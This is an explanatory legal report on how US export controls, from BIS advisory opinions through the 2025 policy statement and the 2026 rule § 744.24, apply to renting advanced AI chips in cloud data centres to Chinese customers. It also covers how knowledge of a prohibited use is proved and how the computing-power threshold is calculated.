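# Export controls on cloud computing for AI training, and how knowledge of a prohibited use is proved

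## How export controls came to cover rented computing power

Export controls are laws that govern which goods, software and technical knowledge may go abroad, to whom and for what purpose. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces most of them through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Since October 2022, these rules have restricted sales of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China. But the rules developed around goods that cross borders, and a developer can train an AI model on chips it doesn't own. Cloud providers rent out computing power on their own machines, often to customers in other countries, and until recently American export law barely covered these rentals.

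In one such rental, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia in March 2025, each with a suitcase of 15 hard drives. *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* (Huang and Lin, 2025), a Wall Street Journal article, describes the trip but does not name the Chinese AI developer that employed them. The drives held 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video clips. The engineers carried the data by hand because sending it over the internet could have taken months. The developer had rented about 300 servers containing advanced Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre. The engineers fed in the data and later took home several hundred gigabytes of results, including the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts and that guide its output), while the chips stayed in Malaysia.

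Huang and Lin reported that it was unclear whether anyone had broken an American rule, because layers of intermediaries usually separate the Chinese user of a chip from the American company behind it. Malaysian law did not settle the matter either. According to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025), the country's trade ministry did not class servers with Nvidia chips as controlled goods and let data centres make their own commercial decisions. The ministry also said that circumventing export controls was illegal, and it offered to help other governments monitor sensitive goods.

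### What needs a licence

The EAR regulate exports of items from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfers, in which an item stays in the same foreign country but gets a new user or a new use. An "item" may be a commodity (such as a chip), software, or technology, which here means the information needed to develop, make or use a product. The controls continue to apply to an American item after its first sale. They also cover many chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so the EAR can apply to a server containing such chips when it is shipped from Taiwan to Malaysia.

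An export can take place inside the United States. *The Export Control Implications of Cloud Computing* (2011), a guide for cloud companies and their customers by the law firm Nixon Peabody, explains that someone who makes controlled technology available to a foreign national there is "deemed" to have exported it.

A licence is permission from BIS for a transaction that the rules would otherwise forbid. Many ordinary products don't need one for most buyers. Whether a licence is required depends on some combination of the item, its destination, its user and its use.

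Whether an export needs a licence usually depends on both the item and its destination. BIS keeps a list of sensitive products and matches each entry to the countries for which it requires a licence. For the chip rules, the most important group is Country Group D:5, which consists of countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that China includes Hong Kong for export-control purposes. The chip rules generally add Macau.

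The user's identity can trigger the licence requirement even where the destination does not. BIS publishes an Entity List of named parties who may not receive specified items without a licence. For advanced chips, it also applies a headquarters test. A seller needs a licence to supply any company that is based in a D:5 country or Macau, or has its ultimate parent there, wherever the company operates. A Chinese developer therefore cannot avoid the requirement by buying the chips through a Singapore subsidiary.

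Controls on use have the widest reach. They cover activities such as work on missiles or on chemical and biological weapons. Some, which lawyers call catch-all controls, apply even to products that would need no licence for any other purpose. Whether a catch-all control applies depends on what the seller knows about the buyer's plans.

Most of these triggers did not apply to the Malaysian rental. In March 2025 BIS was not enforcing a licence requirement for advanced chips based solely on Malaysia being the destination. If a Malaysian company owned the servers, the headquarters test did not apply to it, and the Chinese developer, which would have failed that test as a buyer, bought nothing. The remaining issues were how the chips were used and whether the EAR regulated renting them out. BIS had answered the rental question years earlier, for a very different kind of customer.

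### Three opinions on cloud computing

BIS gives advisory opinions to companies that ask how the rules apply to their business. In October 2008 it received a letter from a company that sold computing capacity over the internet, then a new industry. The company explained that customers stored data or ran programs on its machines, and that it could not see which programs they ran.

In a January 2009 reply, BIS (2009) held that supplying computing capacity is a service outside the EAR, because the provider does not ship or transmit any commodity, software or technology to the user. The computer stays with the provider, and the customer sends it data and receives the results.

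BIS treats computing time as a service, but that treatment does not cover controlled code or know-how that the provider supplies with it. If the provider sends the customer software for connecting to the system, that is an export, unless the software is publicly available and so outside the EAR. The same applies to non-public manuals, instructions or consulting that teach the customer how to use the system.

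Section 744.6 of the EAR also restricts the activities of "US persons", a term that covers American companies, citizens and permanent residents and anyone in the United States. As BIS quoted it in 2009, the section required a licence for any service that a US person knew would directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere. Renting out computing power is a service, so the section applied to cloud providers that had this knowledge, even though the EAR did not otherwise cover what they sold. It did not bind a foreign provider with no American staff, and such a provider might run the data centre in Malaysia.

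The company had also asked who exports the results. BIS reasoned from its definition of an exporter as a person in the United States with the authority to decide to send an item out, on behalf of a party that gets the primary benefit of the transaction. When a foreign customer retrieves its results, the customer gets the benefit, so the provider is not the exporter. The customer is not the exporter either, because it is not in the United States, so nobody has to apply for a licence. Nixon Peabody considered a variant in which an American company uploads controlled technical data to an American cloud and a third party in India downloads it. The firm expected the government to pursue the American company, because it was in the United States and had the benefit of the service. Even that possibility does not exist in the Malaysian case, because the developer brought its own data from China and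 the model was created outside the United States.

The part of the letter closest to the present dispute, and the least remembered, concerns License Exception APP. In 2009 this standing permission let exporters send certain computers abroad without an individual licence, provided that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria did not gain access to them, "either physically or computationally". The EAR thus already limited remote use as a condition of export, and the limit continued to apply once the machine was abroad. BIS confirmed that such a condition survives when the machine is used to provide a service that is itself outside the EAR. But it excused cloud systems from the condition where a customer's work might run on any of many machines and nobody could tell which. This practical reason applies only weakly to a customer who rents 300 servers for one long job.

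BIS added that providers did not have to ask about a customer's nationality, but that a provider who knew of missile work had to consider the customer's location. BIS ended the letter by warning that different facts might bring different obligations, and that the Treasury Department, which administers economic sanctions, might require its own licence.

BIS issued the second opinion in January 2011, after a cloud provider asked whether letting its foreign network administrators see the technology that customers stored was a deemed export. BIS answered that it was not, because a provider that is not an exporter cannot make a deemed export. Clif Burns objected in Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) that the law "deems" people to be exporters precisely when they have exported nothing in the ordinary sense. This objection is hard to answer on the reasoning Burns quotes. The opinion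 also left open whether the customer who stored controlled files is responsible when a foreigner reads them, if neither the provider nor the administrator is. Nixon Peabody advised customers to bar such access by contract but warned that no contract would shift the liability.

BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) answered a company's question about online shops whose customers use a program on the seller's server without downloading it. It applied the 2009 reasoning, under which no software leaves the country because the foreign user only sends data to an American server and gets processed data back. Foreign government customers could therefore use certain encryption programs on a server in the United States without a licence, although they might have needed one to download the same programs. Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* uses the example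 of Adobe Photoshop. A user abroad can do the same work with the program on a server as with a downloaded copy, apart from a slight lag, but only the download counts as an export. BIS added that there "may be export of technology" in such a service, but did not describe when.

DeButts (2014) wrote on the blog Technology's Legal Edge that the third opinion completed BIS's explanation of how companies could lawfully sell cloud services across borders without an export licence. Providers had good reason to read the letters that way, and BIS still had all three posted among its *Advisory Opinions* in May 2026. But BIS wrote the letters in reply to sellers of storage, office programs and general computing time, and none covered a case in which the United States wanted to keep the computing power itself from the customer.

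### From the chip rules to the remote-access rule

On 7 October 2022, BIS placed controls on advanced chips, computers containing them and some of the equipment for making them (BIS, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2023). It issued two more rules on 17 October 2023 to reinforce the first. BIS described the aim as restricting China's ability to purchase advanced computing chips and to manufacture chips critical for military advantage, but a customer who rents computing power does neither.

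Thea Kendler, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department under President Biden, told Huang and Lin that Chinese companies' remote access to American chips was something "we were consistently concerned about". A Biden-era rule of January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule, could have let the department set conditions on remote use for large foreign purchases of chips, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. That same month, after the engineers had been to Malaysia, BIS issued a policy statement on when its existing controls apply to chips used to train AI models.

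Meanwhile, Malaysia imported $3.4 billion of AI chips and other processors from Taiwan in March and April 2025, more than in all of 2024, according to Taiwanese figures cited by Huang and Lin. These imports served Western as well as Chinese customers, so the total doesn't measure the size of the gap in the controls.

BIS moved to close the gap with an interim final rule, which takes effect while the agency is still collecting comments. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) came into force on 19 November 2026 and creates a new section of the EAR, § 744.24. This section requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if the supplier knows that the centre will provide significant volumes of computing power to companies based in a D:5 country or Macau. Separately, the rule makes Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil controlled destinations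 for these chips. Companies based in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, can still receive the chips in those five countries without this licence if the required reports reach BIS.

The new rule uses "super intelligence", or SI, where earlier documents use "artificial intelligence". According to a footnote, the change comes from Executive Order 14434, which replaces the old term with the new one. The meaning is the same, so an "SI semiconductor" is an AI chip, and the term does not indicate how capable a model is.

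The new control applies to the chip, much as the old condition on License Exception APP did, and does not declare renting to be an export. A supplier who ships servers to a data centre with customers covered by the rule makes an export or reexport that needs a licence. If the servers are already installed and the centre later starts serving such customers on a large scale, BIS treats the change as an in-country transfer, even though the servers have not moved. The owner, operator or other party making the transfer must get a licence. The rule does not change the position of a customer who edits photographs on a remote server. The law firm Wiley concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the rule narrows the position of 2009 and 2014 without overturning it.

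Lawyers and BIS disagree about whether export controls covered rentals made before the new rule. According to Wiley, the earlier controls did not stop data centres from giving remote access to customers in countries to which the chips could not be exported without a licence. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's assertions about the legality of past deployments significant but contestable. The disagreement matters to anyone who rented chips to a Chinese company before November 2026, because BIS can penalise past conduct only if a rule already covered it. BIS calls § 744.24 "a logical extension of existing controls", which suggests that those controls did not cover every such rental. They did cover some, because restrictions on weapons-related uses had applied to cloud services since at least 2009, provided that someone knew of the use.

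### Why the answer depends on what someone knew

Shipping documents show a product and its destination, but not the purpose of a computation, and the person who ships a server or rents it out may not know that purpose either. The rules on use therefore depend on what that person knew. Suppose an American provider in 2009 rented capacity to an engineering firm in a country that § 744.6 covered. The provider needed a licence if it knew the capacity was for missile work, but it broke no rule under that section if it had no suspicion of this, even if the machines, price and program were the same. The EAR's definition of knowledge includes "an awareness of a high probability" as well as certainty, so a provider can have knowledge even if nobody told it about the use outright.

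The duty to investigate customers has grown since 2009. That year, BIS accepted that providers could not see what their customers ran, and did not require them to ask about customers' nationality. In 2026 it expects data centres and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on customers, including on any direct or indirect ownership by persons in a D:5 country or Macau.

What a supplier can know also depends on when the Chinese customer appears, and Huang and Lin describe deals that differ in this respect. One fund manager signed up customers in China, Singapore and Indonesia before buying hundreds of Nvidia servers for a data centre in Malaysia. The buyer therefore knew about the Chinese demand when ordering, whether or not the seller did. In another deal, a Malaysian data centre had earmarked 200 AI servers for an American cloud company, but a Beijing firm later took over the lease.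 A manufacturer that had checked the intended customer at the outset would have found the American company.

The developer with the suitcases first rented from its data centre in July 2024, through a subsidiary in Singapore. Nvidia and its vendors then began to check more strictly who was using their chips. Late that year, the data centre asked the developer to work through a Malaysian company instead, which both thought might attract less scrutiny. The developer registered one in Kuala Lumpur with three Malaysian citizens as directors and an offshore holding company as its parent. A vendor who checked only the customer's name and directors would have seen a local business, but the data centre knew the developer was behind it.

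## Identifying the violation: AI training for military or weapons purposes

The Malaysian data centre's knowledge of its Chinese client would not by itself have created a licence requirement under the EAR's controls on weapons and military intelligence, because these controls depend on what the model is for.

### Which purposes require a licence

Three sections of the EAR deal with weapons of mass destruction. Section 744.2 covers nuclear explosives and some other nuclear work, § 744.3 covers rockets and drones, and § 744.4 covers chemical and biological weapons. All three are catch-all controls, so they can apply to an ordinary server. The eCFR, the government's online edition of the regulations, gives the August 2026 text of § 744.3, *Restrictions on certain rocket systems*. That section requires a licence if the exporter knows, at the time of export, that the item will be used to design,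 make or operate rockets or drones with a range of at least 300 kilometres in certain countries, including China. If the rocket or drone is meant to deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, the control applies whatever its range and almost everywhere.

Military intelligence has its own section, § 744.22, with narrow definitions. BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* defines a military-intelligence user as an intelligence or reconnaissance organisation of the armed services or national guard. For China, BIS names the Intelligence Bureau of the Joint Staff Department as an example. A military-intelligence use is work, such as development, operation or repair, on military equipment meant to support one of these organisations. An army logistics unit that trains a model to schedule fuel deliveries is therefore a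 military user but not a military-intelligence user. Other military users come under § 744.21, which BIS did not mention when it explained in 2025 how its rules apply to AI training.

Section 744.6 forbids US persons to "support" the weapons and military-intelligence uses without a licence. eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”* defines support to include any contract, service or employment that the person knows "may assist or benefit" such a use. This is broader than the standard BIS quoted to the cloud industry in 2009, which covered only services that "directly assist" weapons work. BIS's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities* added military intelligence in January 2021 to carry out a 2018 statute.

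In December 2022, Congress passed a one-sentence amendment that let BIS go further and restrict Americans' support for foreign "military, security, or intelligence services" in general, as the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University explained in 2023. BIS's proposed rule *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024) would have used part of this power to extend § 744.6 to ordinary military users, military production and civilian intelligence agencies. The August 2026 text of § 744.6 contains none of these additions and, apart from some work on chip manufacturing, still covers only weapons and military intelligence. An American who helps the fuel-scheduling unit therefore does not breach § 744.6 on that ground alone.

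BIS rarely licenses the uses that these sections cover. It reviews applications involving military intelligence with a presumption of denial, and it refuses to license US persons' support for weapons work if that support would make a "material contribution". A licence to ship chips does not lift the controls on use. Under a January 2026 BIS rule on chip exports to China, the controls on users and uses must not prohibit the transaction, and the recipient must screen out remote users whom those controls bar.

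### The three situations in the May 2025 statement

BIS's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) applied these sections to AI training. BIS described three situations in which a company might need a licence:

| Situation | What the person must know about the training | Who must know it | At what moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplying chips to a cloud provider | The provider will use the chips to train a model for a party based in a D:5 country or Macau | The exporter, reexporter or transferor | At the export, reexport or transfer |
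| Changing the use or user of chips already abroad | The recipient will use the chips to train such a model | The party making the transfer | At the change of use or user |
| Support or services by a US person | The work will be used for, or may assist, the training of such a model | The US person | While doing the work |

Every case also requires knowledge that the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or for a military-intelligence use or user. This condition is easy to miss because BIS put it in the sentence that introduces the list and did not repeat it under each situation. A May 2025 alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring included the condition in the body but omitted it from the opening summary, which described a control on training models for companies from China, Russia and other embargoed countries. Without the condition, the BIS statement would have covered nearly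 every knowing rental of advanced chips to a Chinese developer for training, and BIS would have had much less reason to write § 744.24 eighteen months later.

Suppose first that a manufacturer in Taiwan sells 300 servers to a Malaysian cloud provider. BIS would have to show that the EAR covered the servers and that the manufacturer knew, when it shipped them, who would train a model on them and what the model was for. If the manufacturer learned of a military-intelligence customer only six months later, its shipment did not violate § 744.22.

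In the second situation, the provider itself may be responsible, even if it is a foreign company, because the EAR still apply to the chips abroad. BIS defines a transfer here as a change in "end use or end user", but then refers to use "by the transferee". That wording fits a customer who leases and controls whole servers, but it fits an ordinary cloud rental less well, since BIS held in 2009 that the customer receives a service and the provider keeps the machine. A provider accused under this part of the statement could argue that it transferred nothing. BIS could reply that the use of the chips had changed, even though the provider still held them.

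The third situation requires a US person to be involved, but no chip has to move or change its use. In CSET's example, a French cloud company has a data centre in Indonesia. An American employee who sells computing time there, knowing that it will support nuclear weapons work in China, needs a licence. If no US person takes part in the sale, § 744.6 does not apply. A separately incorporated foreign subsidiary of an American cloud company is not a US person, although its American managers and staff are. CSET warned that the rule might therefore encourage foreign providers to take Americans off their sales and support teams.

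### What force the statement has

The policy statement did not amend the EAR. In American administrative law, an agency uses such a statement to explain how it reads its rules or intends to apply them, but a penalty has to rest on the rules themselves. A charge over AI training would therefore cite a section such as § 744.22 or § 744.6, and the accused could dispute BIS's reading of it. BIS could have issued a binding rule instead. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (BIS, 2026) notes that the agency's governing statute allows it to change export rules without first asking for public comment.

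Lawyers disagreed about whether the BIS statement created new controls. National Law Review's *BIS Issues Four Key Updates on Advanced Computing and AI Export Controls* (2025) announced "new end-use controls", while Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) followed BIS in calling the statement an update to earlier advisory opinions. In National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* (2025), a lawyer at Sheppard Mullin wrote that BIS had reiterated existing controls. This last description is the best, because every prohibition in the statement depends on a section that already existed. But the same article went too far in concluding that no American export control would restrict cloud services once the AI Diffusion Rule was gone, because § 744.6 had long restricted services that a US person knew would help weapons work.

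The statement still matters in practice because a company that has read it can hardly claim that it never connected AI training with export controls. BIS also warned that it could put foreign parties on the Entity List for training models that "could support" weapons or military-intelligence uses, even if they had broken no rule. Crowell & Moring compares this threat to a secondary sanction, which penalises foreigners for dealings outside American jurisdiction. "Could support" is a much easier standard for BIS to meet than the one for a violation, which requires knowledge that the model "will be used" for a prohibited purpose.

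An enforcement case would test BIS's reading of these sections. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) traces BIS's positions on cloud computing since 2009 and mentions no penalty over AI training. The omission is weak evidence that none exists, because the paper is mainly about a pending bill.

### From the customer to the model to its use

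To prove a violation in the first situation, BIS needs evidence that the customer was based in a D:5 country or Macau, or was acting for someone who was. It must also show that the customer wanted the chips for training, that the resulting model was meant for weapons work or military intelligence, and that the supplier knew all this when it shipped the chips. Ownership records may identify the customer, and technical records may show the training. The model's purpose is usually the hardest part to prove.

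A general-purpose model has no fixed use when a developer trains it on a broad collection of text, images or code. The finished model may summarise commercial contracts for one user and intercepted messages for another. A military use may appear only later, when someone adapts the model with a small amount of specialised data, perhaps on different chips. The purpose of a narrower model is easier to judge. If a customer trains a model only on radar images of warships, the data is evidence of a military purpose, though not necessarily of an intelligence purpose.

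BIS need not prove that the supplier was certain of the purpose. Awareness of a high probability is enough, but awareness of a mere possibility is not. In the policy statement, BIS determined that access to advanced chips for training "has the potential to enable" weapons and military-intelligence uses. Many capable models have that potential, so this general finding does little to show what one supplier knew about one customer.

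Section 744.3 requires a licence when an exporter knows that an item is for a rocket or drone in one of the listed countries but cannot find out the range of that rocket or drone. The exporter must still know that the item is for a rocket or drone, however, and § 744.22 has no equivalent rule for an exporter who knows only that a customer will train a capable model.

The chips train the model, and the model may later help to design a weapon. BIS's statement treats the purpose of the model as the purpose of the chips, and some sections support this reading better than others. As printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), § 744.2 covers items used "directly or indirectly" in nuclear work. Section 744.22 applies when an item is intended "entirely or in part" for military intelligence, and under § 744.6 it is enough that a service may assist. Section 744.3 has no such wording, so a supplier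 charged under it could argue that its servers were used to train a model and that only the model was used to design the missile.

Under § 744.22, BIS may notify a company in advance that a particular export needs a licence because there is "an unacceptable risk" of military-intelligence use. BIS can send this notice, which lawyers call an is-informed letter, without proving the customer's purpose. A company that then ships without a licence cannot say it was unaware of the requirement. However, BIS must already suspect the deal, and the letter does not make earlier shipments unlawful.

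### Three customers

Suppose a Chinese university with defence contracts rents servers in Malaysia to train a language model. The contracts show that it works for the armed forces, but not that it is a military-intelligence organisation or that this model is part of the contracted work. BIS would need evidence linking the model to military intelligence, such as an intelligence project's budget that pays for the rental or a contract under which the Intelligence Bureau will receive the model. With such a link, the university's other plans for the model would not be a defence, because § 744.22 applies to items intended "in part" for military intelligence. BIS would still have to show that the supplier knew of the link. If the university trained the model for a missile-design contract, § 744.3 would be the more natural charge.

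CSET observes that it is "nearly impossible" to be confident that any Chinese organisation is purely commercial, partly because of China's policy of military-civil fusion, which joins civilian and military development. This uncertainty is a good reason for a supplier to be careful, but it is poor evidence of a violation. If the policy alone proved a military-intelligence purpose, it would prove one for every Chinese customer, and the purpose condition would have no effect.

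A commercial laboratory might train a chatbot and publish it for anyone to download, and a military-intelligence unit might adopt it two years later. The adoption does not make the original sale of servers to the laboratory a violation, because the test under § 744.22 is what the supplier knew at the time of the export. But it may lead investigators to older evidence, such as emails showing that the laboratory had discussed the unit's needs with its supplier before the sale. After the adoption, an American engineer who helps the laboratory train the next version, knowing that the unit is waiting for it, may be supporting a military-intelligence user under § 744.6.

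The third customer is an intermediary that hides its client, as the developer's Kuala Lumpur company did. The first difficulty is identifying who the model is for. The supplier may know nothing of the client, although BIS warns exporters not to "self-blind" to avoid a licence requirement. The intermediary knows who its client is, and if it buys the servers and passes them on, it is the party making the transfer, so its own knowledge counts. If it only resells computing time and employs no US persons, BIS would have to argue that the resale changed the use or user of the chips.

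Secrecy is also weak evidence of what the model is for, since a purely commercial Chinese developer may want to avoid scrutiny too. A false name may help prove that the parties expected trouble over a Chinese customer, but BIS would need separate evidence of a weapons or military-intelligence purpose.

### Chips that stay in the United States

A Chinese company can also rent advanced chips in an American data centre. The chips are neither exported nor transferred within a foreign country, so renting them does not fall under §§ 744.2 to 744.4 or § 744.22. The remaining provision is § 744.6, which a provider in the United States, unlike one abroad, cannot avoid by changing its staff. But § 744.6 applies only if the provider knows that its service may assist weapons work or military intelligence, so it does not cover renting chips in Virginia to a Chinese company that uses them to train a shopping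 assistant.

The Center for Technology and Statecraft estimates that data centres in the United States supply about 13% of China's remote access to American AI chips, most of it to ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok (Rogelberg, 2026, *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips*). It also estimates that by the end of 2026 ByteDance will be renting the equivalent of about 60,000 of Nvidia's top Blackwell chips from American providers, with a range from 10,000 to 200,000. Some of that capacity may not serve Chinese AI laboratories. Rogelberg also cites the Carnegie Endowment's view that Chinese companies probably prefer to rent in other countries because Washington can gather intelligence more easily on its own soil. Section 744.24 does not cover these American rentals.

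American providers may also know little about their customers. CSET pointed out in 2023 that the EAR did not require providers to collect customers' identities or locations, so BIS could act only if it later discovered that a provider had known of a prohibited use. The Commerce Department (2024) proposed that providers verify foreign customers' identities and report when a foreign person trained a large model that could be used for malicious cyber activity. The reporting proposal relied on an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

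The AI Diffusion Rule instead controlled the finished model by placing the parameters, or weights, of some advanced models on the list of controlled items. It presumed that certain cloud services would lead to the unlicensed export of those weights. According to Faegre Drinker (2025), it also added a warning for providers in the United States that train an advanced model for the American subsidiary of a foreign company and then hand over the weights. BIS never enforced the rule, and the November 2026 rule removed the special classification for weights, as Morrison Foerster notes.

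Congress is considering giving BIS broader power. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act 369 to 22 in January 2026, and the bill was in a Senate committee as of March. Latham & Watkins explains that it would let BIS regulate foreign persons' remote access to items under American jurisdiction, including chips inside the United States. Senator Dave McCormick, a sponsor, argued that BIS currently "has no authority to require a license" when someone trains a model remotely. His claim overlooks § 744.6, but it fairly describes how BIS treats an ordinary commercial rental in an American data centre.

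The Senate version mentions training models that can help design, acquire or use weapons of mass destruction. This would shift attention from what the customer intends to what the model can do. BIS could test a finished model for such abilities, but a provider deciding whether to accept a rental would have to predict them before training began.

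## Identifying the violation: large-scale computing for companies based in China

Under § 744.24 of the EAR, in force since 19 November 2026, BIS needs to show that the supplier knew the chips would go to a data centre that would provide a large amount of computing power to a company based in a D:5 country or Macau. Nobody has to predict what a model will be able to do, and BIS does not need to show that anyone planned a weapon or even trained a model. The university with defence contracts and the laboratory with the chatbot had very different purposes, and BIS would have struggled to prove either, but § 744.24 applies equally to both if they rent enough chips.

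In the preamble to the rule, BIS justifies this with a general finding that computing power on this scale can train and run models capable of supporting military and intelligence work, such as weapons development and cyber-espionage. BIS made a similar finding in its May 2025 statement but still required knowledge of a prohibited purpose. In the November 2026 rule, the finding is the reason for the licence requirement, so BIS does not have to prove it again in each case. BIS still has to prove the location of the customer's headquarters, the quantity of computing power and the supplier's knowledge of both.

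### When a supplier needs a licence

The section covers the advanced chips in entry 3A090 of BIS's product list and the computers containing them in entry 4A090, as Morrison Foerster explains. It also covers certain products that contain such chips but are listed elsewhere, for example as encryption equipment, along with related software and technology. It does not cover high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the processor, which is listed separately within entry 3A090.

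Morrison Foerster points out that the November 2026 rule cancelled most of the AI Diffusion Rule but kept the provision that extends the EAR to foreign-made advanced chips, whatever their destination.

Section 744.24 also removes an exemption that foreign manufacturers often use. Under the EAR's *de minimis* provisions, a foreign product usually falls outside American control if controlled American parts make up generally no more than 25% of its value. Suppose a European company builds a prefabricated data-centre hall, and American chips account for a fifth of the price. The company might normally ship the hall to Japan without considering the EAR. But according to Morrison Foerster, it cannot rely on the exemption if there is knowledge of a prohibited use at any point in the supply chain.

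The supplier must have this knowledge at the time of the export, reexport or transfer. The EAR's usual definition of knowledge applies, so awareness of a high probability is enough. But the supplier must know about the scale of the service as well as the customer. A manufacturer that knows a data centre has Chinese tenants, and reasonably believes that they rent 100 chips in total, does not have the knowledge that the section requires. Both facts are still much easier to document than a military purpose. A contract usually states how many servers a customer is renting, and a company register may show who owns the customer.

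The access may be direct or indirect, and the data centre may provide it "to or for" the company in question. This wording would have mattered for the developer whose engineers carried hard drives to Malaysia. The developer rented through a Kuala Lumpur company with an offshore parent. If the ownership chain on paper ended offshore, the Kuala Lumpur company might itself have passed the headquarters test. But the data centre would still have been indirectly providing computing power to a Chinese developer, and it knew this.

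BIS expects a supplier's due diligence to cover partial ownership as well as the location of a customer's headquarters. If a Chinese investor holds a 10% stake in a Singapore company, for example, the supplier has reason to ask who controls the company, even though the stake alone does not mean the company is headquartered in China.

BIS reviews applications for these licences case by case, but it presumes denial for military-intelligence uses. A large rental to a Chinese company can therefore be allowed, and the violation is going ahead without a licence.

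### The threshold in chips and months

BIS treats a volume of computing power as significant if it exceeds 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. The TPP of one chip is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips.

Nvidia's H100, a standard chip for training large models in 2023 and 2024, performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Multiplying 989 by 16 gives a TPP of about 15,800. The chip is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, but those are half as long, so the TPP is the same. Nvidia advertises speeds twice as high for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some of the zeros, but TPP under the EAR is based on the ordinary, or dense, speed. A compliance officer who used the sparse speed would calculate a limit of 379 chips, half the correct number.

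| Hardware | Approximate TPP | Quantity that fits within 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One H100 (the version used in large training servers) | 15,800 | About 758 chips |
| A server with eight H100s | 127,000 | 94 servers |
| A GB200 NVL72, a rack with 72 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips | 2,880,000 | 4 racks |

The developer with the suitcases rented about 300 servers. If each held eight H100s, a common arrangement, their aggregate TPP was about 38 million, more than three times the threshold.

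TPP measures how fast a customer can compute, but the total computation also depends on how long the customer uses the chips. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, reported that training its V3 model in 2024 took 2.788 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour). DeepSeek used the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower connections between chips but the same TPP. On 758 of these chips, the training would take about 3,680 hours, or 153 days.

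Five months is a rough estimate because it depends on the chips running continuously and the smaller cluster working as efficiently as DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's figure also leaves out earlier research and trial runs. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips for about two months. A foreign data centre that supplied that many chips today would be far above the threshold, at about 32 million TPP. If it supplied 750 chips, it would be below the threshold and could deliver the same model about three months later.

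The threshold depends little on total computation. A customer who rents 5,000 H100s for a weekend reaches more than six times the threshold but gets only 240,000 GPU-hours, less than a tenth of what V3 needed. Renting 750 H100s for a year provides about 6.6 million GPU-hours, enough to train V3 twice, without ever exceeding the threshold.

A limit on capacity can delay a training run of V3's size but cannot prevent it, though it is a more serious obstacle to larger runs. Developers now train their leading models with far more computing power than DeepSeek used in 2024, and a run ten times the size of V3's would take more than four years on 758 H100s. Few developers would wait that long for a model that competitors would have overtaken. The limit is also well suited to restricting heavy use of finished models, because a company needs enough chips to answer millions of users at once and can't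 make up for a shortage by waiting. BIS says it wants to restrict both training and running advanced models.

Because the threshold uses TPP, a customer cannot get around it by renting fewer but faster chips. However, a fixed TPP limit does not adjust for better training methods, which let a developer produce a more capable model with the same hardware.

### Several customers and several sites

The result may also depend on whether BIS counts customers separately or together. Suppose a data centre in Japan rents 200 H100s to each of five unrelated Chinese companies. No single customer comes near the threshold, but together they use 1,000 chips, with an aggregate TPP of 15.8 million. For new shipments, the preamble refers to computing power for "an entity" based in a D:5 country or Macau, which suggests a separate count for each customer. For data centres that already provide such services,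 it refers to "companies". Wiley's summary also uses the singular, while Morrison Foerster uses the plural. A cautious operator would add all such customers together. The section is meant to control what data centres supply, and a separate count would let one centre serve any number of medium-sized Chinese tenants.

According to Morrison Foerster, the threshold applies to a single data centre or to "linked data centers", which are connected so that they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. For example, an operator might give a Chinese customer 300 H100s at each of three sites. If the sites are linked, BIS counts them as one and the customer has access to about 14 million TPP, but if they work independently, each provides less than 5 million.

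A customer running three separate experiments may notice little difference between these arrangements. Links between sites matter a great deal for one large training run, because the chips must constantly exchange intermediate results. The rule on linked sites therefore covers the arrangement most useful for training a large model. But it also gives operators a reason to divide their networks, and Morrison Foerster advises those with several sites to consider keeping the computing power for Chinese customers separate from the rest. The firm also suggests that companies comment on the threshold and on how BIS adds up capacity, which they can do until 19 January 2027.

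A customer can also spread its work among unrelated providers. Four unlinked data centres with different owners could each rent 700 H100s to the same Chinese company, giving it 2,800 chips in total. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS measures access at each data centre or linked group, so none of the four would exceed the threshold. If the four were in fact working together as one service, BIS could try to prove that they were linked, but it would need records from each of them.

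### Customers who arrive after the chips

The supplier's knowledge at the time of shipment determines only whether the shipment needed a licence. A later change of customers can require a separate licence.

In one of the Malaysian deals, a data centre set aside 200 AI servers for an American cloud company, and a Beijing firm later took over the lease. If this happened today and each server held eight H100s, the Beijing firm would have access to about 25 million TPP. The manufacturer would not have broken § 744.24 by shipping servers it believed were for the American company, but the data centre would need a licence before it let the Beijing firm use them. Morrison Foerster notes that this duty applies even if the company holding the chips took no part in the original purchase, so it also covers a data centre that bought its servers second-hand.

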